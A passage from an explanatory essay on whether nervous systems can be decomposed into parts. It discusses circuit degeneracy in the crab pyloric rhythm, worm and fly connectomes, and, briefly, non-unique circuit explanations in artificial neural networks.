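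Their more serious argument, in the follow-up chapter to *Constraints on localization and decomposition*, is that if what a part does depends on the state of the whole system, a list of parts and their functions may no longer be accurate when the situation changes. Dependence on context does not by itself prevent decomposition, because the context can be one of the components, as the cue is in Mante and colleagues' network. In their monkeys, the directions for motion, colour and choice also stayed nearly the same whichever cue appeared, but the experiment covered only two contexts. If the directions shifted with every new task, an explanation would need a separate set of parts for each task a monkey can learn.

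## Is there one mechanism to find when many circuits produce the same behaviour?

Explaining a behaviour might also require a separate set of parts for each animal. Neuroscientists usually study a behaviour in many animals and pool the results, assuming that all of them produce it in the same way. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, is good for testing that assumption because researchers can find the same neurons in every animal and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythms in a dish.

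### How the pyloric rhythm arises

*Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes the crab ganglion's two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing, takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle, and the pyloric rhythm, which moves the chewed food on, takes about one second. About a third of the ganglion's 26 neurons form the core of the pyloric circuit.

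Each pyloric cycle starts with the anterior burster (AB), a neuron that produces bursts of pulses by itself. Electrical junctions connect it to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, so all three fire together as a pacemaker. They inhibit the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric (PY) neurons, which stay silent during the burst. The inhibition also prepares these neurons to fire by making the voltage inside them more negative, which opens channels that let positive charge in. When the inhibition fades, this inward current helps push the neurons past their firing threshold, an effect physiologists call rebound.

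LP rebounds first, partly because its own channels let it recover sooner. LP also receives more of the inhibition from AB, which ends quickly, while the PY neurons receive more of the inhibition from PD, which lasts longer. When the PY neurons fire, they inhibit LP and help end its burst. Then the pacemaker fires again and silences both LP and the PY neurons. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, so the order does not come from each neuron exciting the next.

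According to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, researchers worked out the circuit's connections by recording inside the neurons and deleting single cells. This is a successful decomposition, in which each part has a distinct job. But *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* (2025) calls the origin of the rhythm "still not rigorously understood", and notes that most of the ganglion's neurons burst irregularly in isolation. This doubt is mainly about why the rhythm is so stable, and less about which neuron does what.

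### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a lobster's neurons and synapses must be tuned to produce this rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They used five versions of the AB/PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mixture of ion channels, the pores that carry current across a cell's membrane. The seven synapses between the neurons could each have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. They simulated every combination of the 150 sets of neurons (5 × 5 × 6) and 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths (5⁴ × 6³), or 20,250,000 circuits in all.

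About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, fell within the normal range on all 15. These still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits and is also weak in real animals. Even among 633 circuits that matched one chosen rhythm to within 10 per cent on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range.

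Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different circuits produce the same behaviour. We can't infer from the 2.2 per cent figure how common degeneracy is in nature, because the figure depends on which neurons and connection strengths the researchers chose to test. They chose only AB/PD models that produced bursts by themselves, and only LP and PY models that rebounded from inhibition, with the LP models rebounding sooner. All 20 million circuits therefore contained a pacemaker and two suitable followers. The simulations showed that many sets of parameters can implement the same mechanism, but they were not designed to test whether a different mechanism could produce the same rhythm.

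Simpler models suggest that a circuit could produce the same behaviour by a different mechanism. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) used simulated evolution to produce circuits with the pyloric firing order. Even among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their permitted range. In the standard form of this kind of model, a single neuron can't oscillate alone, so the rhythm must come from interactions between neurons. An experimenter could distinguish such a circuit from a real ganglion by disconnecting the neurons, because the ganglion's pacemaker would keep bursting.

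### How much real crabs differ

*Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, by Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), reports recordings of the pyloric rhythm from 69 crabs. The average cycle lasted between 0.53 and 1.44 seconds, depending on the crab, but each neuron started and stopped firing at a similar fraction of the cycle in all of them.

The researchers also measured the inhibition of LP in 22 ganglia. The synapse from AB had an average strength of 97 nanosiemens, with a standard deviation of 32, and the synapses from PD averaged 57, with a standard deviation of 23. Ganglia with a stronger synapse from AB tended to have weaker ones from PD, so the total had a standard deviation of 29, compared with about 39 (√(32² + 23²)) if the two had varied independently. Another current in LP, which a neuromodulator switches on, varied almost sixfold between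 crabs.

Goaillard and colleagues saw two possible explanations for such variation. An unusual value of one property may be offset by another, as seems to happen with the two sources of inhibition, or the property may not matter much. Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, found evidence for the second. They measured the shape of the inhibitory current that LP receives in each cycle, and found no linear correlation between features of that shape and LP's own voltage-dependent currents. They then blocked most of the natural inhibition with a drug and used a computer to supply 80 artificial versions. The features that differed least between crabs had the largest effect on when LP fired, while features that had correlated with its timing across crabs had little effect.

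This result suggests that comparing healthy animals can miss causes. If a property has to stay within a narrow range for the circuit to work, it will hardly vary among those animals, and so it will hardly correlate with anything.

### The average of many circuits

Pooling accurate measurements from different animals can produce a model that behaves like none of them. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002), Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues built 2,000 model neurons with random amounts of five types of ion channel. Of these, 164 fired one pulse per burst. They treated these 164 as if they were the same neuron in different animals and built a new neuron with the average amount of each channel, which fired three pulses per burst.

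| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Pulses per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A neuron needs enough sodium current to start a second pulse and enough of a certain potassium current to reset the cell after the first. A neuron short of either fires only once. On a graph of sodium against potassium, the one-pulse neurons therefore form an L, and their average falls in the space between its arms, where neurons have enough of both currents to fire again. When the researchers built 500 more model neurons whose values were within about one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired single pulses.

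Measuring each type of channel separately doesn't reveal this, because low values are common for both. A researcher has to measure both in the same cell. Averaging often works, and it did for the model neurons that fired two or more pulses per burst. When it fails, averaging over more animals doesn't help, just as adding volunteers doesn't sharpen a brain map that averages misaligned areas.

### Circuits that change within one animal

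Neuromodulators are substances that change how neurons and synapses respond. According to *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, cutting off their supply from other parts of the crab's nervous system slows the pyloric rhythm and shifts the relative timing of its neurons.

A neuromodulator can also make a neuron join another circuit. The two lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neurons normally fire with the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) describes how the neuropeptide Gly¹-SIFamide, a small protein-like messenger, makes LPG more excitable, strengthens its rebound after inhibition and lets it keep firing for longer. LPG then also produces slow bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm, without needing synaptic input. The pyloric rhythm speeds up during these bursts, and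 this effect disappeared when the researchers killed the LPG neurons with light.

The two circuits therefore can't be modules with fixed membership. A wiring diagram wouldn't show the switch either, since the connections stay in place. Neuropeptides complicate the worm's wiring diagram in a similar way. Eve Marder, whose laboratory did much of the work on the ganglion, has cautioned that a connectome alone can't explain what a circuit does.

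This is a clear case of the context dependence that Silberstein and Chemero described, but it hasn't prevented decomposition, because researchers can name the peptide, the neuron and the properties that change. But a full account would be long, since many neuromodulators act on the ganglion and each combination may need its own description.

### Differences that appear under stress

Crabs live in water whose temperature varies widely. The review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes how warming speeds up the pyloric rhythm while the neurons keep their places in the cycle. Normal activity persists from about 7 to 27°C, according to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) found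 in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* that the rhythm crashes at lower temperatures when the surrounding fluid is unusually acidic or alkaline.

Marder (2018) explains in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that every crab copes with large disturbances, but extreme ones reveal differences between animals that are not visible in the normal rhythm. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* shows the same thing in models, and also that a single model can withstand a simulated drug at one temperature and fail at another.

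Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, looked for a pattern in these weaknesses. They built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but widely different conductances, then changed the conductances at random. Each model had its own sensitivities, but all of them tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the conductances inside their neurons. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since it changed 27 conductances at once inside the neurons but only seven at the synapses. In the leech's heartbeat circuit, *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (2019) attributes individual differences in timing mainly to synapses. The findings are compatible because the property that differs most between healthy animals may not be the one that does the most damage when disturbed.

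A stable rhythm in the nerves does not guarantee stable behaviour. Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*, recorded from the crab's motor nerve and stomach muscle together. As they warmed the preparation, the nerve kept firing rhythmically, but the muscle contracted less and failed before the nerve did. Stimulating the nerve at the faster rate typical of warm conditions partly restored the contraction. The faster rhythm therefore helps keep the stomach working, although it looks like a side effect of heat when only the ganglion is studied.

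### One mechanism or none?

If a mechanism is a particular set of channel densities and synaptic strengths, then crabs have no common mechanism for the pyloric rhythm, and better measurements won't reveal one. But the explanation in terms of a pacemaker, inhibition and rebound applies to all of them, and it predicts how changes to the circuit affect the rhythm. A faster pacemaker should produce a faster rhythm, and the fast and slow circuits in Prinz and colleagues' simulations had different pacemakers. If LP receives mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast, PY should fire first, and it fired first in both circuits of this kind that Prinz and colleagues show.

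The pacemaker account could be wrong about a particular crab, for example one whose rhythm continued unchanged after the loss of AB and PD. "The neurons fire in turn", by contrast, fits every animal and explains nothing. A sceptic may be right that some description will always be vague enough to do this, but an abstract mechanism should count as real if it passes tests like the removal of AB and PD in animals whose parameters differ.

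The abstract account can't predict the temperature at which a given crab's rhythm will crash, because that requires measuring the crab's own parameters together. Degeneracy therefore limits what a general explanation can predict, but it does not show that no general explanation exists. Larger circuits may differ between animals at the abstract level too. Researchers have studied few of them enough to tell, because they can rarely find the same neuron in two mammals' brains.

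### Artificial networks with different starting points

Two artificial networks with the same design and training data usually end up with different weights if they start from different random values. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda analysed small networks that had learned, from different starting points, to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The networks used the same general algorithm, but chance determined which of several possible components each one used. They resemble the crabs in this respect. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on clock-face arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, and found that small changes in design or starting values could change the algorithm itself.

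The evidence from language models is less direct. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found that the algorithms of circuits stayed fairly consistent during training and across models of different sizes, even when the components that carried them out changed. They also cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time. Retraining an autoencoder from a new starting point can yield different features, although together they occupy much the same subspaces. The model under study stays the same, so this variation comes from the autoencoder, and a subspace that keeps reappearing is a safer candidate for a part of the model than any single feature.

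### Several explanations of one network

Even a single network may not have a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, trained networks on simple logical functions and made them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One function was "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another could check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". Both always give the same answer, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which one it uses.

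Interpretability researchers try to settle such questions by running a network on one input, replacing the activity of some units with their activity on another input, and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network used a proposed algorithm. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several locations in the network. The network also contained many smaller circuits that computed the function on their own, and the same circuit could have more than one consistent interpretation.

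Some of these explanations may be true at the same time. A network can contain two circuits that each perform the whole task, just as each side of a mouse's premotor cortex can store a plan. Incompatible interpretations of one circuit are a more serious problem. But "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are at most 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test. A richer task would rule out more candidate explanations, though it would also allow more.

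*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested language models with roughly one to two billion weights on questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France" in the example) above the correct one ("Paris"). Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each chosen group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

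Much of this apparent degeneracy may be simple addition, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each neuron shifts the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.5. If that preference is 1.9, any four neurons can reverse it, and the 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If it is 4.9, reversing it takes ten neurons, and any two groups of ten must overlap. Yavuz found a similar pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the preference was below 4 and in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Such subsets could be interchangeable contributions to one mechanism rather than rival mechanisms.

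*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, using only options that a reasonable researcher could defend. The evidence for the circuits did not hold up when these choices changed. The different circuits found for one behaviour were also not functionally interchangeable, unlike the crabs' circuits, which all work alike. This makes the disagreement harder to explain away, because the circuits can't all be complete accounts of the same computation.

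Méloux and colleagues discuss no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, only that it predict a network's behaviour or help people change it. Such predictions need testing under unusual conditions. Two crab ganglia with the same rhythm in cool water may fail at different temperatures, and two explanations that give the same predictions for ordinary inputs may likewise give different ones for rare inputs. Researchers can search for inputs where the predictions differ and run the network on those.

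## Has the worm's complete wiring diagram explained its nervous system?

Researchers worked out the crab ganglion's connections by recording from its neurons and deleting them, but they mapped the connections of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* long before they could record from most of its neurons. The hermaphrodite, the more common sex, has 302 neurons that researchers can identify in every animal. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, a map of the synaptic connections in a nervous system, with about 5,000 synapses. They made it by slicing worms thinly, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and following each neuron from one slice to the next. The worm is therefore a good test of whether brains resist decomposition only because researchers can't see how the neurons connect.

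### Circuits found with the map

A worm backs away from a touch near its head and crawls forward after a touch near its tail. In 1985, shortly before the full map appeared, Martin Chalfie and colleagues traced the connections from six touch-sensitive neurons, through five pairs of intermediate neurons, to 69 neurons that drive the muscles. They then killed chosen cells with a laser and tested the worms' responses to touch. They found that touches near the tail act through a pair of neurons called PVC, while touches near the head act through a pair called AVD and, in older worms, also through a pair called AVB.

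The touch-sensitive neurons also have synapses onto many cells that probably aren't involved in the movement. Chalfie's team used the wiring diagram to identify candidate cells, then used the laser to find out which of them mattered. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, researchers later combined the map with genetics and electrical recordings to study how worms respond to temperature and chemicals, mate and lay eggs. Each of these successful decompositions covers a single behaviour.

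Researchers can also look for a circuit without following the wiring. Worms learn to avoid harmful bacteria, and *Compressed sensing-based approach identifies modular neural circuitry driving learned pathogen avoidance* describes a search for the neurons responsible. The researchers used light to silence a different combination of neurons in each of 29 strains of worm, covering 87 neurons in all. Each strain gives one equation, in which the contributions of its silenced neurons add up to the change in avoidance. Because 29 equations with 87 unknowns have infinitely many solutions, the researchers looked for one in which few neurons contribute.

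For example, suppose silencing A and B together removes 60 per cent of the avoidance, and so does silencing B and C. Either B alone accounts for the 60 per cent, or A and C each do and B contributes nothing. The method selects B because that explanation needs only one neuron. The finding that a small set of neurons matters therefore depends partly on the assumption that few do, and silencing those neurons individually can test the finding. Adding up contributions can also miss neurons that compensate for each other, as the two sides of the mouse's premotor cortex do.

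### Does the wiring predict activity?

Many neuroscientists hoped the map would also predict activity across the whole nervous system. To test this, they needed recordings in which they could identify each neuron. Eviatar Yemini and colleagues (2021) engineered worms, called NeuroPAL, whose neurons glow in a fixed arrangement of colours. They found no correlation between how neurons were wired together and how closely their activity rose and fell together. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that this result divided researchers in the field, and that another team replicated it the following year.

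Correlated activity is a poor guide to wiring, however, even when the wiring completely determines the activity. If neuron A excites both B and C, the activity of B and C will rise and fall together even if they aren't connected. Broader features of the wiring are more closely related to correlated activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites recordings in which the most highly connected neurons, called hubs, were strongly associated with correlations across the brain, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted those correlations.

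A more direct test is to activate one neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms with the NeuroPAL colours whose neurons had also been made to respond to purple light and to glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still but awake for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light, lasting half a second or less, at a single neuron and recorded the rest. By combining data from 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. The resulting signal propagation map shows which neurons respond when another is stimulated.

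The map includes indirect effects. If neuron A activates B and B activates C, then A and C count as functionally connected. Randi and colleagues required a response to be consistent across trials and worms, and only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met that standard. They used a separate test to identify pairs with no functional connection, and many pairs passed neither, so we can't conclude that the other 94 per cent don't communicate.

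A neuron was more likely to respond when it was directly connected to the stimulated neuron, and less likely the more steps separated them. Yet a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed the test for having *no* functional connection.

The researchers simulated the whole network to find out what the wiring predicted when all the indirect routes were included. They took connection strengths from the anatomical data and used gene activity to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The predictions fitted the measured responses worse than assuming the same average response for every pair of neurons would have (R² below zero). The researchers then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections on the map. The fit improved but remained poor.

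It is hard to infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory because a neuron can send both kinds of signal to the same partner. The neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide.

### Signals outside the synapses

A neuron can also affect cells it has no synapse with by releasing neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. To see how much this contributed, Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this kind of release. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected in the mutants, and predictions from the wiring came somewhat closer to the measured responses, though the fit was still poor.

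The clearest example is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should hardly have responded. The only short routes from RID to these neurons run through single-contact synapses, each found in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

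A search for more such cases found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. That is about 4 per cent of the functional connections, but it is probably a lower bound, because the search would miss pairs that communicate through both synapses and peptides. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as between other pairs, so peptides in the worm do more than slowly adjust how excitable neurons are.

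Also in 2023, another team, including the neuroscientist William Schafer, published a map of the worm's possible peptide signals. They matched the neurons that make each peptide with those that have a receptor for it. The Transmitter reports that, on this map, the average neuron has more peptide links than synaptic ones. But the map only shows where signals could pass, and many of the links may be inactive at any given time. It matches the stimulation experiments on one point, since AVD is among its 25 most connected types of neuron and also appears often among the 53 pairs. In UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, Schafer suggested that peptide networks may process information differently from synaptic ones.

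The wiring diagram is incomplete because it omits peptide signalling. As in the crab, this signalling doesn't prevent decomposition, because researchers can still identify the sender, the peptide and the receiver.

Neurons can change what their activity represents, which is a harder problem for a fixed list of parts and functions. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded from moving worms and modelled how each neuron's activity related to behaviour. Many neurons reflected several behaviours at once, and some changed what they encoded when the worm's state changed. As in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, recordings alone can't show whether such a neuron processed its inputs differently or received different ones. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent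 dynamic connectivity* also models the influence of one neuron on another as changing with context. If that is right, connection strengths measured in a motionless worm may not apply to one searching for food.

### Different modules, same wires

Two later analyses from Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, which also produced the signal propagation map, seem to contradict each other. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the wiring of 188 neurons in the head with the functional connections among them. An algorithm that groups neurons with similar patterns of connections divided the wiring into 20 modules and the functional connections into six. Most of the functional modules contained neurons from many wiring modules.

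The exception was the pharynx, the muscular tube that a worm uses to feed. Its neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Of the 20 neurons in the pharyngeal module of the wiring diagram, 15 belong to a single signalling module, which contains only two other neurons. Even this module is less isolated than the wiring suggests, because pharyngeal neurons send many signals to the rest of the head, some probably by peptide.

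Only two of the signalling network's 16 hubs were also hubs in the wiring. These two neurons, a pair called AVE, help drive backward crawling.

Some of this mismatch may come from the measurements. Neurons observed more often tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71), although Dvali and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the hubs. The method also misses much inhibition, because it can detect inhibition only in neurons that are already active. The signalling network has only 1,151 links, compared with 3,250 in the wiring, so an algorithm has less evidence for drawing fine boundaries.

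Still, the signalling network does have modules. In about 70 per cent of the relationships between its modules, connections were dense within each module and sparse between them, as we would expect in a nearly decomposable system. One module contained all but one of the interneurons for crawling and many of the sensory neurons that guide it. The worm's nervous system may therefore have real modules that are hard to identify from its wiring.

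The second analysis found a much closer link between wiring and signalling. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a model in which each neuron's activity at the next time step is a weighted sum of other neurons' current activity, plus noise. Weights could be nonzero only where the map shows a connection. They fitted the weights to recordings from the stimulation experiments and tested the model on worms not used in the fitting.

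The model's predictions correlated with neurons' responses 92 per cent as strongly as the responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. If the correlation between groups were 0.5, for example, the model's would be 0.46. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through the neurons between them. Adding connections that were not on the map didn't improve the predictions. Scrambling the connections made the predictions much worse, and according to The Transmitter, so did no longer restricting the model to connections on the map.

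Both results can be true because the same wiring can produce different patterns of signalling. Suppose neuron A connects to neurons B and D, which both connect to neuron C. Stimulating A by 1 raises B and D by 1 each, and B then raises C by 0.5. If D also excites C with a strength of 0.5, C rises by 1, and A and C are functionally connected although no wire joins them directly. If D inhibits C with the same strength, the two effects cancel and C doesn't respond. The signals travel along the same wires in both cases, so an algorithm given only which neurons are connected can't distinguish them, but a model that learns the strengths and signs of the connections from recordings can.

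The wiring diagram helps such a model partly by limiting which connections it has to fit. There are 35,156 possible one-way connections among 188 neurons, and the diagram rules out about nine-tenths of them. Without this restriction, a model has so many weights that the fit can easily reflect noise rather than real influences. But the scrambled networks had just as few connections and still did worse, so the worm's actual wiring must also contain information about how signals travel.

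It is less clear why this model succeeded when Randi and colleagues' fitted model had done poorly. The two models made different assumptions, and the researchers scored them differently. Responses to the same stimulation varied between trials and between worms, and a score that ignores this variation counts it as the model's error, even though no fixed model could predict it. But the 92 per cent figure shows only that the model captured most of the repeatable part of the responses. If that part was small, the model still missed most of what the neurons did.

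The success of the wiring-based model also doesn't show that peptides are unimportant. If a peptide from neuron A excites neuron C, and the wiring also connects A to C through neuron B, the fitting procedure can strengthen that route and attribute the peptide's effect to the wires. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the laboratory, raised a similar concern in The Transmitter, that only the model "knows" where the causality comes from. Killing B would test a particular case, because if the signal passes through B, the response in C should disappear. Leifer thinks most signalling follows the wires, while Creamer adds that signalling outside synapses may matter a great deal for individual pairs of neurons.

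The worm's wiring does not seem especially good for computing in general. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used it as a fixed artificial network and trained only a small output stage to perform various tasks. Randomised networks often did better. This doesn't conflict with Creamer and colleagues' result, because a diagram can be informative about how a worm's neurons affect one another without being the best design for an unrelated task.

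### A circuit for changing direction

With measured strengths and signs, researchers can also model how a group of neurons produces a behaviour. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, studied 15 neurons involved in switching between forward and backward crawling. Five promote forward movement, eight promote reversals, and the two AVD neurons connect to both groups. The activity of neuron *i* in their model, xᵢ, follows this rule:

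τ × rate of change of xᵢ = f(xᵢ) + β × Σ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σ Aᵢⱼ × max(xⱼ, 0)

The first term, f, makes each neuron tend to settle at either a low or a high level of activity. The second describes electrical junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level, and the third describes chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is active. The map supplies the relative strengths of the electrical junctions (W) and shows which synaptic weights (A) must be zero. The other synaptic weights, including their signs, and the overall influence of the electrical junctions (β) come from recordings of 22 worms. The constant τ sets how quickly activity changes.

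The simulated neurons switched between the forward and reversal states at irregular intervals, much as real ones do. But Morrison and Young drove them with the recorded activity of 112 other neurons, which in a real worm also receive signals from the core neurons. If those 112 neurons reflected the worm's changes of direction, as many neurons in flies and mice reflect movement, some of the switching came from the input. The model also leaves out PVC, the pair of neurons through which Chalfie's worms responded to a touch near the tail, because the recordings didn't include them.

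### Measuring every neuron's response

*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending this approach to the whole animal. For each neuron and muscle cell, researchers would find the function that relates its output to its inputs and to the worm's internal state, including effects that bypass synapses. They would then connect these functions to a simulated body. The simulation would succeed if it reproduced the worm's behaviour, and its variation, under many conditions and interventions.

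Researchers need to test models of a nervous system with interventions, because matching behaviour is weak evidence that a model is right. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) shows that a worm connectome can make a simulated fly walk realistically. Haspel and colleagues argue that researchers can't recover the interactions between neurons from behaviour, or even from spontaneous activity, and they cite the many versions of the lobster's circuit that produce the same rhythm. They therefore call for experiments that stimulate each input to a neuron, and combinations of inputs, while recording every neuron. No single worm could supply all these data, but researchers can pool results across worms because each neuron is much the same from one worm to the next.

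The number of combinations makes this a large project, though perhaps not an impossible one. At Randi and colleagues' pace of one stimulus every 30 seconds, a 40-minute session allows 80 stimuli. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs, so stimulating every pair once would take about 570 sessions. Stimulating every group of three once would take about 57,000. Each combination would need to be tested repeatedly in hungry, well-fed, resting and active worms. The wiring could shorten the list considerably by showing which neurons are likely to influence the same target. However, Haspel and colleagues note that some of the worm's neurons keep separate signals in different compartments, so a single function for the whole cell may be too coarse.

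By late 2026, researchers had made substantial progress but were still well short of this plan. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reports that recent techniques have greatly increased the scale and precision of stimulation experiments in the worm. The *Master Reference List*, a design document for OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate the animal, names Randi and colleagues' recordings as the main data for checking the project's model of brain-wide activity. But those recordings cover only the head and were made by stimulating one neuron at a time, in a strain that crawls at no more than a fifth of normal speed even when free to move. The September 2026 review *Connectomes* still describes simulations that have to estimate the strengths and signs of connections because the wiring diagram omits them.

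Even a perfect simulation would be a set of 302 interacting functions, too many for anyone to follow without a shorter description. *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) offers a possible one. It treats the worm's electrical, synaptic, monoamine, peptide and hormonal connections as five separate networks and assumes that, when signals can take several routes, only the strongest route determines the result. Each network then reduces to a handful of dominant feedback loops, some of which match known circuits. The assumption is questionable, because Creamer and colleagues predicted responses well by adding up all the routes. If two routes carry signals of 3 and 2, the total is 3 if only the strongest counts and 5 if they add up, so blocking the weaker route in a living worm would help to decide between the two assumptions.

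## How much has the fly's wiring diagram explained?

For particular circuits, the wiring diagram of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has been easier to use than the worm's, even though the fly has more than 400 times as many neurons. Many of the fly's neurons belong to types that occur repeatedly in the brain, and researchers have bred flies in which they can switch a chosen type on or off with light. They can therefore derive a prediction from the diagram and test it in a living fly.

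In 2023 *The connectome of an insect brain* described the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has 3,016 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord) appeared as a preprint in 2025 (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*) and in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the male map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and the two sexes share about 95 per cent of their brain cells.

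### What a map leaves out

The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts a 2012 debate at Columbia University between the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon about the value of mapping a brain's connections. Seung argued that a complete map could give insight into perception and memory. Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection would still not understand how a brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

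The following year Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm, and Eve Marder, who studies the crab ganglion, wrote a commentary on what researchers would need to know besides the wiring. A map does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs, or which neuromodulators are changing those responses. It often shows several parallel routes between two neurons, but not which is in use. The fly maps also omit electrical synapses, and Marder told The Transmitter that without them researchers will miss many parallel routes.

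Like the worm's map, the fly maps don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so researchers use software to predict each neuron's transmitter from how its synapses look in the images. Some of these predictions are wrong, and *Connectomes* adds that glutamate can have either effect in a fly, depending on the receiving cell. Simulating a fly's brain therefore requires adding assumptions to the map, and a successful simulation supports the map and the assumptions only together.

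### How the fly's compass holds a heading

The best-understood circuit in the fly's central brain tracks which way the fly is facing. Theorists worked out its principle in the 1990s to explain neurons in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction. They proposed a ring attractor, which is like the line attractor for eye position but closed into a loop. Each neuron on the ring stands for a heading. Active neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit all the others, so activity gathers into a single bump, which can rest anywhere on the ring.

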